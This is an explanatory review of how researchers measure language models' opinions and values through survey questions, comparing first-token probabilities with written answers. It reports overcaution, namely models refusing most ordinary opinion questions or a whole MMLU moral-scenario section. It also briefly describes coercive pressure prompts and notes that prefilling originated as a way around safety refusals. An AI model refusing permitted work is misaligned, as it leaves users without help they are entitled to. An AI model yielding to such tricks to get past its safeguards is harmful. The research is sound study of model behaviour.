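Pew runs the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people in the United States who answer its surveys repeatedly. Santurkar and colleagues took 15 of these surveys from 2017 to 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy, race and trust in science. They edited the questions only enough for each to make sense alone. The resulting dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions. Pew also records each respondent's age, income, religion and party, so the researchers could calculate how the whole population and each of 60 groups answered.

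The prompt contains the question, the options with a letter in front of each, and "Answer:". The options stay in Pew's order, for example from "A great deal" to "Not at all". The researchers then took a first-token reading from the log probability, lp, of each letter. For a question with four options and a fifth labelled "Refused", the share of option A is

D(A) = exp(lp(A)) / [exp(lp(A)) + exp(lp(B)) + exp(lp(C)) + exp(lp(D))]

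The formula leaves out "Refused" because it has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". The researchers calculated a separate refusal rate by dividing the probability of E by the total probability of all five letters.

OpenAI returned probabilities for up to 100 tokens per position and AI21 Labs for up to 10, so an answer letter could be missing from the list. The researchers gave a missing letter the smaller of two numbers, the probability left over by the listed tokens and the lowest probability on the list, because its true probability can't exceed either. If ten listed tokens add up to 0.97 and the least likely has 0.004, the missing letter gets min(0.03, 0.004) = 0.004. This is an upper bound, so it can make rare options look more popular than they are, and two missing letters always get the same value.

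To compare the model with people, the researchers numbered the options 1 to N and calculated the Wasserstein distance W. This is the smallest total movement of probability, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. The alignment on one question is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose options 1 to 4. For a model that puts everything on option 1, one has to move 30% by one step, 20% by two and 10% by three, so W is 1.0 and the alignment is 0.67. A model that puts everything on option 4 gets 0.33. A model that gives each option 25% gets 0.83, which is better than the model that always chooses the most popular answer.

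### How the models compared with the public

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now out of date. Four were base models, and the developers had tuned the other five, mostly with human feedback. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public's overall opinions than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

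The base models' answers were closest to those of people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. For example, the base model ada had an alignment of 0.811 with very conservative respondents and 0.791 with very liberal ones, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 had alignments of 0.661 and 0.711 respectively. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups with low alignment scores for every model.

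The tuned model's scores are lower for both groups, partly because text-davinci-003 put a probability above 0.99 on one option for most questions. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was over 99%. The researchers found that its answers had converged on the most common opinion among liberals and moderates and no longer reflected the disagreement within those groups. The scoring rule may also favor the base models. Ada, the smallest model in the study at 350 million parameters, had the highest score with all five ideological groups. As the worked example shows, a model can score well by spreading its probability widely, even with little understanding of the question.

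The researchers also told the models to answer as a member of a group, such as Republicans or Hindus. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others. The models' political leanings also varied by subject. For example, text-davinci-003's answers were liberal overall but closer to those of conservatives on religion.

When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options or changed the instructions, scores shifted a little, but the ranking of the models and the groups they matched stayed largely the same. The valid mass, which is the share of probability a model puts on the options, was at least 30% on average. All of these checks used probabilities, so they couldn't show whether a model would express the same opinion in a conversation, which the researchers said was an open question.

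### Comparing the first token with the text

Wang and colleagues selected 414 OpinionQA questions, aiming for questions about views on public issues rather than facts about the respondent. They gave the questions to six open-weight chat models from 2023: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

The researchers used four instructions. The first was only to select one of the options. The second added that the model should give just a single letter, and the third added that it should start its answer with a single letter. The fourth included a template with dummy options, "Option 1" to "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C". The researchers asked every question ten times, with the options in a different random order each time, and averaged the results.

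They took the letter with the highest probability as the first-token answer and, unlike Santurkar and colleagues, included "Refused" among the possible answers. They used a classifier to identify which option the model chose in its written reply. Searching the reply for a letter gave the right option only 55% of the time, so they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a version of Mistral 7B on most of them. It was right on 99% of the labelled replies held out from training. All the labelled replies came from the second instruction, so the classifier may be less accurate on replies to the other instructions.

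The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the 70-billion one. For comparison, two unrelated random choices among five options would differ 80% of the time. Mismatch rates were generally lower for the Mistral models than for the Llama models. The rates fell from the first instructions to the third, except in the newer version of Mistral 7B, and rose again with the template in five of the six models.

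Wang and colleagues also measured how much each answer changed when they shuffled the options. They used entropy, which is 0 if the model chooses the same option in all ten orders and grows as its choices vary more.

| Model | First token, "select one" | Text, "select one" | First token, "start with a letter" | Text, "start with a letter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
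| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The text answers were usually more consistent than the first-token answers, especially in the smaller Llama models. Mixtral was the only model with more consistent first-token answers, and the older Mistral 7B showed almost no difference. Some of the text's advantage probably comes from refusals. The researchers counted all refusals as the same answer, so a model that declines a question in all ten orders looks perfectly consistent.

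### Why the two answers differ

In the main experiment, the models always wrote their most probable token, so a reply started with the leading letter whenever that letter was the most probable token overall. A mismatch therefore usually means that the reply started with something else, or started with a letter and then gave a different answer.

Many replies opened conversationally. When asked how American colleges compare with those in other developed countries, one model began "Sure! Based on the information provided in the question, I would answer" and then chose C, "Above average". The first-token reading compares the probabilities of the answer letters at the point where the model is about to write "Sure". The most probable letter there may not be the one the model chooses a dozen words later. Another model chose both C and D, which can't be detected by looking only at the most probable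 letter.

Refusals were another important cause of mismatch. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused most often, 51.4% of the time, while the 70-billion-parameter one refused less than 10% of the time. In some refusals the model chose the "Refused" option, and in others it said that it had no personal opinions. Wang and colleagues still found considerable mismatch when they left refusals out. Even if every refusal by the smaller model had caused a mismatch, refusals would account for only about 51 percentage points of its 66% mismatch rate.

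These refusal rates are far higher than the 1.8% to 3.8% that Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's three largest tuned models, but both the models and the measurement differed. They counted only the probability of the letter for "Refused", so a reply beginning "I don't have personal opinions" didn't count as a refusal. Their method gave the base models refusal rates of 13% to 21%, which don't necessarily mean those models tended to decline, since a model that spread its probability evenly over five letters would get 20%.

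The prompt template caused a third problem. When it contained "Answer: C", the first-token reading of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt asked the model to start with a letter. The researchers had shuffled the options, so opinions couldn't explain the preference for C. The written answers were spread more evenly. When the template ended in "Answer: A/B/C" instead, both the first token and the written answers shifted towards A and B. Wang and colleagues conclude that example answers don't suit opinion questions, because these questions have no correct answer. Santurkar and colleagues had used the "Answer: C" template to check the robustness of their own results.

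### An opinion from a model that would decline

Wang and colleagues quote a model that, when asked for its opinion of the European Union, wrote that it had no personal opinions. Rescaling can hide such a reply, as in the earlier yes/no example. The invented probabilities below show how this can happen even when the survey offers a "Refused" option.

| First token | Probability | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
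| A (very favourable) | 0.020 | 21% |
| B (somewhat favourable) | 0.060 | 63% |
| C (somewhat unfavourable) | 0.010 | 11% |
| D (very unfavourable) | 0.005 | 5% |
| E (refused) | 0.005 | left out |
| "I" (as in "I don't have personal opinions") | 0.900 | left out |

The reading gives 84% in favour of the European Union. The separate refusal rate is 0.005 / 0.100, or 5%, so the researcher gets no warning from it either. Comparing the letter for "Refused" with the other letters doesn't help, because B still has the highest probability.

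Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, object to forcing a choice in this way. They studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and offers four levels of agreement with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, and 10 of these used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. They argue that if a model would not normally take a side, the side it takes when made to choose is poor evidence about the model.

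They tested ten models without any such pressure. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers at all, and the fourth gave one. The most compliant model, Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to about three-quarters of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, but only 6% simply refused to answer. Most gave arguments, usually for both sides. The researchers then tried stronger prompts, including one that said the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, while GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers.

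Röttger and colleagues looked only at written answers, but their objection to forcing a model to choose applies even more strongly to first-token reading. In writing, GPT-4 could keep declining to answer, however forceful the prompt. When a researcher rescales the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to 1, the method assigns every model an opinion on every question, even if the model would have declined to answer in writing.

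### Evidence from newer models

Conversational openings also caused errors in models newer than those Wang and colleagues tested. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-4, mostly on questions of knowledge and reasoning. They note that "A" can also be the leading token because it begins a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C". Their remedy, prefilling, starts the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and reads the next token. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, prefilling raised the measured accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 33.9% to 72.1%. Using an instruction in the prompt instead raised it to 70.2%.

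Prefilling is a sensible fix when every question has a correct answer. Its drawback on opinion questions is that the model finds it much harder to decline. The technique began as an attack to get around safety refusals. Researchers who use it in an opinion survey should therefore also record how often the model declines without it.

Refusals have become less common in some models. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, put political questions to ten recent models. When the prompts also described the user, most open-weight models refused less than 1% of the time on the first attempt, though the Llama models refused more often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts even after retries. The researchers also compared multiple-choice answers with free text in seven open-weight models.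 The two correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases. Unlike the test by Wang and colleagues, this one compared two kinds of written answer. The result suggests that asking for a letter can change the opinion a model expresses, even when the researcher reads the text.

In other recent tests, the main difficulty is that the probabilities are extreme. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked Qwen3-4B pairs of yes/no questions in both orders. The answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs, and for 7 of 8 when the model played a survey respondent. In spot checks with repeated sampling, the probabilities matched the model's written answers, but they gave little information beyond which answer was more likely. Kang argues that researchers should check how spread out the probabilities are before treating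 them as a survey distribution.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same concentration on a single option in a public-opinion benchmark. In every model family the researchers could compare, the tuned models matched the human answers less closely than their base versions did. This fits what Santurkar and colleagues saw in text-davinci-003. Asking a tuned model to describe in a single reply how people would answer more than halved the error compared with having it play many respondents. That supports Wagner and Abend's proposal to ask for probabilities in words, at least for estimating public opinion.

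### Which answer counts as the model's view

A mismatch between the first token and the text doesn't show which one reflects the model's view, or whether the model has a view at all. A defender of the first-token reading could argue that "I don't have personal opinions" is a stock phrase the model learned in training, and that the probabilities of the answer letters show which way it would lean if it answered.

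Exam questions have correct answers, so they allow a partial test of the two readings. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on MMLU, the written answers were more accurate than the first-token readings for all six models. The difference was largest where the two readings often disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got 41.0% right in its text and 34.9% by first token, while Mixtral got 66.3% and 65.9%. The first token therefore usually understated what a model could do on these questions. But the same Llama model refused every question in a section on moral scenarios, so its text scored zero there, which reflected its unwillingness to answer more than a lack of knowledge. The first-token reading did much better in that section.

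A low valid mass isn't conclusive either. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a model is about to write something other than the answers the researcher is comparing. In one test, models were shown an exam question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The allowed answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the models often began by answering the exam question. In Qwen3-4B, the five numbers together had a typical probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaled forecasts from three Qwen3 models predicted whether a reader would be right no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.49. Prefilling the reply raised the average AUC to 0.62.

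In another test, Guo and colleagues measured P(True) for the same family of models' answers to trivia questions by comparing the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". The models were about to write the label "(A)" or "(B)" instead, so the two words together typically had less than one ten-millionth of the probability. Yet the comparison separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.86. A tiny share of the probability can therefore be informative, but they could tell whether it was only by checking the scores against known outcomes.

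An opinion question has no known outcome to check the letter probabilities against. To show that they reveal a real leaning behind a refusal, a researcher would need to find that they predict something else, such as the side the model takes when a user asks it for an essay. The side a model takes in writing can vary too. When Röttger and colleagues asked two models for pieces such as blog posts, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. This looks more like a consistent shift between the two formats than separate changes of opinion. Small changes to the writing task also reversed some answers, 13 for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

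Written answers are better evidence than first-token probabilities of what users will read, and they should come from the kind of request users actually make. First-token probabilities can show how the model distributes its preference among the options when it has to choose one, as long as the researcher describes the result that way. Röttger and colleagues similarly recommend limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting in which the researcher tested them.

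## Scoring methods compared on surveys of values and voting

Researchers put survey questions to language models for two purposes. Some want to measure a model's own values, such as how important it rates family or religion, and these measurements should stay the same when only the layout of the question changes. Others want to predict how people would answer, so they describe a person in the prompt and ask what that person would say. These predictions should match what people actually said, regardless of the model's own values.

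*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares three scoring methods for measuring a model's own values. First-token reading was about as stable as written answers when the prompt changed. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods for predicting people's answers and advises against first-token reading.

### Three scores for the same answer

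Shen and colleagues took 206 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as family, religion, migration and politics. They put the questions to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, most of them tuned to follow instructions, and scored every answer in three ways.

The token score is based on the probabilities the model gives to the option letters as the first token of its answer. This method is still common. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reads choices between two alternatives from the probabilities of "1" and "2", and *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the digits 1 to 5 for levels of agreement.

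The sequence score uses the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". Shen and colleagues took the inverse of its perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its *n* tokens:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

They then rescaled the scores of all the options to sum to 1. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also scores whole answers to World Values Survey questions by their likelihood.

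For the text score, the model wrote ten replies at a temperature of 1, and the researchers counted how often it chose each option. If a reply contained no valid option, they split its vote equally among all the options. A small number of samples can easily miss a minority answer. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7.

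They measured stability in two ways. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the leading option changes between two versions of the prompt. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole distributions P and Q with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. If two options move from 10% and 90% to 40% and 60%, the distance is 0.30, but there is no mismatch because the same option is still the more likely one. If they move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the more likely option changes, so there is a mismatch, but the distance is only 0.02. Most of the base models in the study had more mismatches than their tuned versions but smaller distances, as in the second example.

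### Which score was the most stable

The researchers used three prompts that should not affect anyone's values. The first simply told the model to choose an option, the second started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and the third included a worked example about which animal lives in the water.

The sequence score changed least on average, with the smallest distances in every model and the lowest mismatch rates in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Neither the token score nor the text score was consistently better than the other. Larger models were more stable with all three scores, but mismatch rates in the mid-sized models were high enough that Shen and colleagues urge caution even when a researcher averages several prompts.

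Some of the sequence score's stability probably comes from its formula, which uses the geometric mean of an option's token probabilities. The options are already in the prompt, so once a model has written "A.", the rest of that option is almost certain. Suppose two options have four tokens each, the letters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the remaining tokens have a probability of 1. The geometric means are 0.974 and 0.562, which rescale to 0.63 and 0.37. If a new prompt changes both letter probabilities to 0.5, the first option's token score falls by 40 percentage points and its sequence score by only 13.

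The formula also favours long options. An option whose letter has a probability of 0.6 scores 0.84 if the answer is three tokens long, while one whose letter has a probability of 0.4 scores 0.86 if the answer is six tokens long. A preference for the longer option would persist across many changes of prompt, but it has nothing to do with values. Shen and colleagues themselves point out that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but meaningless.

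They also measured the effect of looking up the wrong form of a token. In models such as Bloomz, switching between "A" with a space in front and "A" without one could change the leading answer on more than half of the questions. The text score doesn't have this problem, and for the other two scores they included both forms in all their main results.

### Option order and labels

Shen and colleagues also reversed the options, so that "Very important" was labeled D instead of A, or replaced the letters with digits. Answers still changed considerably, even when averaged over the three prompts. The sequence score was again the most stable, and this time the text score was more stable than the token score in the Llama and Qwen families. Models whose answers changed often with the prompt also tended to change their answers with the options. For the token score, the two mismatch rates correlated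 at 0.90 across models.

A model can be biased towards a label, such as the letter A, or a position, such as the end of the list. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on both biases. In one study it cites, LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% of the time on a balanced set of 1,000 questions, while GPT-3.5 was biased towards C. Removing the letters substantially reduced the imbalance, which suggests that labels mattered more than positions in that study.

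Position can still have a large effect. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models and reports results from earlier experiments. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Only 8% of its answers were fully robust to reversing the order of the options, compared with 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

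The usual remedy for label bias is to ask again with the options in other positions and average the results. With two options, the result depends on whether the researcher averages margins or probabilities. Suppose a model favors option X over option Y by a margin of 1 in log-odds, and the letter A over the letter B by 3. When X has the letter A, its margin is 1 + 3 = 4 and its probability is 0.98. When X has the letter B, its margin is 1 − 3 = −2 and its probability is 0.12. Averaging the margins gives 1, which removes the label bias exactly and gives X a probability of 0.73. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, which makes the model look almost indifferent.

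This calculation assumes that the preference for a letter is the same for every question, but it may still help explain a result that Didenko and colleagues cite. In that result, models' survey answers moved closer to uniformly random after researchers adjusted for order and labels. Part of that shift could come from averaging probabilities that strong label biases had pushed to opposite extremes.

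### Adding a country to the prompt

A useful score should change when the question calls for a different answer. Shen and colleagues told the models to answer as someone from the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico or Egypt. They then compared the results with that country's survey answers, using the alignment measure from the Pew study described earlier.

Naming the country improved alignment in every case except the text score of Llama 3.2 3B. In most models, the token score improved the most. The text score barely changed in Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Shen and colleagues conclude that the written answers do not capture a real change in the model. But users see only the written answers, so the token score may exaggerate how much naming a country changes the answers they get.

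### Measured values and rated actions

People often measure a model's values because they want to know how it will behave. To test whether measured values match behavior, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write ten everyday situations for each survey question, each with two possible actions that reflect opposite values. In one situation about the importance of family, a character's spouse suggests that elderly parents move in with them, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility.

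Each model rated how much it favoured each action, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the probability the model gave to the matching end of the survey scale. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. Smaller models and models that followed instructions poorly often showed no significant correlation or a negative one. The correlation for the text score reached about 0.4 in two Qwen models, but the text score was not consistently better in the other models.

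These correlations are hard to judge because the study doesn't include a human comparison. Someone can value family highly and still think assisted living is the kinder choice. GPT-4 filtered the situations, but the researchers did not check all of them by hand. Unstable survey scores would also weaken any correlation, although averaging over prompts and option orders should have reduced this. The study also doesn't show how the models act, since rating an action is still just answering a question.

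Other researchers have found similarly weak links. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which measured values correlated below 0.3 with behaviour in a donation task. *STONIC* (2026) compares the values models express when they rate a response, choose between two or write their own. According to Didenko and colleagues, it found a median rank correlation of 0.04 between a model's questionnaire answers and the values in its free text. A model that rates tradition highly on a questionnaire may therefore write advice that shows little sign of valuing tradition.

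### Eight ways to predict a vote

Ahnert and colleagues used real surveys in which each person's answers were known. The surveys covered vote choice in the United States in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025, as well as seven Pew questions on social and cultural change. For each respondent, the researchers gave the model a prompt that listed characteristics such as age, religion and party identification, and instructed it to act as a political scientist predicting the person's answer. They generated 32 million simulated answers from ten open models, counting twice the two Qwen 3 models that they ran both with and without reasoning.

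Three of the methods use token probabilities. Plain first-token reading adds up the probabilities of all tokens that identify an option, such as "Don" for Donald Trump. A restricted version blocks every token that does not belong to an option. The answer-prefix method prefills the reply with "My answer is".

Three other methods make the model write its answer in a fixed computer-readable format. In restricted choice, the software lets the model fill in only one of the valid options. Restricted reasoning adds a field for an explanation before the answer. With a stated distribution, the model writes a probability for every option, as Wagner and Abend recommend.

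In the last two methods, the model replies freely and then classifies its own reply, either as one option or as a distribution over all of them.

The researchers used regressions to compare each method with plain first-token reading, controlling for the model and the answer format. For individual voters, they used a macro-averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each option equal weight. For groups, such as women or people from one state, they measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. An asterisk marks a difference that was significant after correction for multiple tests.

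| Method | Individuals, US 2016 (higher is better) | Individuals, Germany 2025 (higher is better) | Groups, US 2016 (lower is better) | Groups, Germany 2025 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, restricted | +0.082* | +0.066 | +0.105* | −0.069 |
| Answer prefix | +0.013 | +0.059 | +0.049 | −0.202* |
| Restricted choice | +0.148* | +0.218* | +0.045 | −0.287* |
| Restricted reasoning | +0.138* | +0.196* | +0.061* | −0.312* |
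| Stated distribution | +0.118* | +0.216* | −0.028 | −0.296* |
| Free text, one option | +0.127* | +0.184* | +0.072* | −0.306* |
| Free text, distribution | +0.114* | +0.177* | +0.038 | −0.319* |

For individual voters, restricted choice gave the largest improvement in all three elections. For groups, first-token reading did badly in Germany, but in the American election no other method was significantly better and three were significantly worse. The German questions had nine or ten options and the American one had three, so first-token reading may work less well with a long list of parties. But the prompts were also in different languages, and the study couldn't separate these two explanations.

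On the Pew questions, restricted choice did slightly worse than first-token reading for groups, and a stated distribution did slightly better. Restricted choice gives only one answer per simulated person, so it loses any uncertainty about that person. Kreutner and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Ahnert and colleagues, found the same order on these questions with a different distance measure.

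### Agreement across answer formats

Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in four formats: as full text or with letters, each in the original and the reversed order. They measured agreement between the four predictions with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the predictions agree 80% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

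| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Answer prefix | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First token, restricted | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Stated distribution | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Restricted reasoning | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Free text, distribution | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Restricted choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, one option | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

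Plain first-token reading was the only method that did not become much more consistent in larger models. Ahnert and colleagues point out that perfect agreement isn't necessarily the goal, because a short description of a person often leaves their vote uncertain. But a prediction that changes when "Trump" moves from the top of the list to the bottom does not reflect that uncertainty.

The gap between first-token reading and restricted choice is surprising, because restricted choice also depends on token probabilities. The software blocks invalid tokens and the model picks from what remains. The main differences are the instruction to use a fixed format and the point in the reply where the model chooses. Position alone can't explain the result, since the answer prefix also moved the reading to a later token and helped much less. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that fixed formats resemble the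 tasks developers tune models on. They didn't test reading the probabilities of the options inside the fixed format.

### Trouble with reasoning models

For the two reasoning models, Ahnert and colleagues took the token probabilities immediately after the reasoning. The token methods were especially likely to give invalid answers for these models, because the next token often did not belong to any answer option.

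Reasoning also did not consistently improve the predictions. Averaged over all methods, it raised Qwen 3 32B's individual score on the Pew questions but lowered its individual scores for all three elections. The researchers used only the models' default reasoning, so a more structured approach might do better.

Ahnert and colleagues recommend that anyone simulating a survey justify the choice of method, avoid the token methods and try the fixed formats first. Free text performed about as well as the fixed formats but needed far more computing time. This advice is for predicting people's answers, and they write that it remains to be shown whether their results apply to measuring a model's own alignment.

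### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Shen and colleagues tested whether a model's own answer stayed the same, while Ahnert and colleagues mainly tested whether a prediction was right. A first-token reading can be stable and still predict people badly. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) notes that other comparisons of these methods also differ in what they compare and in their objectives.

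The two studies also computed their text scores differently. Shen and colleagues asked for a letter and searched the reply for it, so their text score measures almost the same choice as the token score. Ahnert and colleagues let the model answer freely and then classified the reply. They counted invalid answers as wrong in the individual scores, whereas Shen and colleagues spread an invalid reply evenly over the options, which hides some of the failures.

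The two studies' results mostly agree where their tests are most alike. When Shen and colleagues changed the order or labels of the answer options given to Llama and Qwen models, the models' text answers were more stable than the answers read from token probabilities. Seven of the ten models in the other study belong to those two families.

The result about countries does not establish that token scores are better for simulating people. Shen and colleagues reported how much each score improved, not how close it finally came to the human answers, and a score that starts further away has more room to improve. They also named only a country, while Ahnert and colleagues listed many characteristics of one person.

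The evidence doesn't rule out using token scores to measure a model's own values, provided the researcher includes every form of the answer token and varies the order and labels of the answer options. The evidence against token scores is much stronger for predicting individual votes. Neither study shows which score best matches what a model would tell a user, because stability tests don't detect disagreement between the first token and the text, such as that found in the earlier Pew comparison.

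### Reasoning and repeated sampling

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, studied written answers to 143 World Values Survey questions. He compared direct answers with answers that followed a written justification. He also compared greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token, with random sampling. The table gives the mean squared difference between each model's average answers and those of people in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 1.

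| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. Mistral's answers could therefore look fairly close to American opinion or further from it than Germans are from Iranians, depending only on how the model generated them. Sampling reduced the difference in every case. Libovický recommends combining sampling with reasoning, which gave the best result for three of the models, but EuroLLM did much better with direct answers.

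He found that the average stabilizes after about 100 samples, and that comparing whole distributions takes several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used between 1 and 10. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models because they treat a model's values as a distribution. Reading the token probabilities could replace this sampling when the model answers directly, but not when it reasons first.

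Reading token probabilities for each question separately also misses how the answers are correlated. For example, people who want a larger role for religion in society may also tend to hold particular views about family. Libovický gave the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so he could calculate correlations between answers across repeated runs. He compared these with the human correlations using self-correlation distance. Mistral with reasoning and sampling had the best average answers, but its distance from the American correlations was 1.62, while the populations of different countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Its answers were more consistent with one another than people's are. A model can therefore match the public on each question without reproducing how people's answers are related.

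### Models whose only output is a probability vector

In September and October 2026, several companies released what they call decision models. These return a probability for every point on a rating scale and write no text, so they can't refuse or give an invalid answer. Users can turn to them when a commercial interface no longer returns token probabilities, as is now the case with many. The only documentation is on the providers' own pages, so outsiders can't be sure how the models calculate the probabilities.

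*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 14 decision models with 47 ordinary language models, using a Lithuanian workplace survey with 68 items and 263 respondents. Each model received the profiles of 100 respondents, including their age, education and job.

To get a single answer from a vector, a researcher can round its average, take the most probable point or draw a point at random. The results can differ widely. If the points from 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30, the average is 2.95, which rounds to 3. But 3 has a probability of only 0.05, and the most probable answer is 1.

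Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a similarity score that combines answer distributions, correlations and other properties of the survey. Switching from rounding to the most probable point raised the decision model Jev 1.13's score from 0.681 to 0.786 and moved it from 27th to 5th place among the ordinary language models. Most of the gain came from the least reliable component of the score. The researchers recommend choosing the method before looking at any scores.

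Random draws matched the human distribution of answers to each item best, but they weakened the correlations between items in every decision model. To see why, suppose half of a workforce is enthusiastic and answers 5 to two items, the other half is discontented and answers 1 to both, and the profiles don't distinguish the two groups. The correct vector for everyone on each item is 50% on 1 and 50% on 5. If a researcher draws the two answers separately, half of the simulated people get a 1 on one item and a 5 on the other, and the perfect correlation disappears even though both vectors are right.

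Ordinary language models answered all the items in one text, so later answers could depend on earlier ones. Most of them reproduced the pattern of correlations between items better than any decision model did with either of the two non-random methods. But their correlations tended to be too strong, with an average of 0.36 in the median model compared with 0.22 among the human respondents. Libovický also found overly strong correlations in several of his models.

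Averaged over the 100 profiles, the vectors came much closer to the human answer distributions than rounded answers did, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.04 to 0.16 compared with 0.22 to 0.41. They predicted individuals' answers poorly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a score that penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the person's real answer. By this measure, every decision model did 6% to 55% worse than using other respondents' answer frequencies as the prediction for each person.

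The profiles contained little information that helped predict answers. A regression trained on the same information from 163 other respondents beat the plain frequencies by only 1%. The vectors ranked people about as well as this regression, but their average was off and their predictions were too spread out. Mixing each vector with the plain frequencies worked about as well as the regression, but the best weight on the vector was only 5% to 25%. This correction requires real answers from a similar population, which researchers who use a model instead of a survey usually don't have.

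## How wording, negation and persuasion move the answer

Reversing the order of the options, as in the survey comparisons, doesn't change what each option means, but rewording a yes/no question can swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". A model that follows the content should then switch its answer, while one that leans towards a particular word will not.

### Legal questions in five wordings

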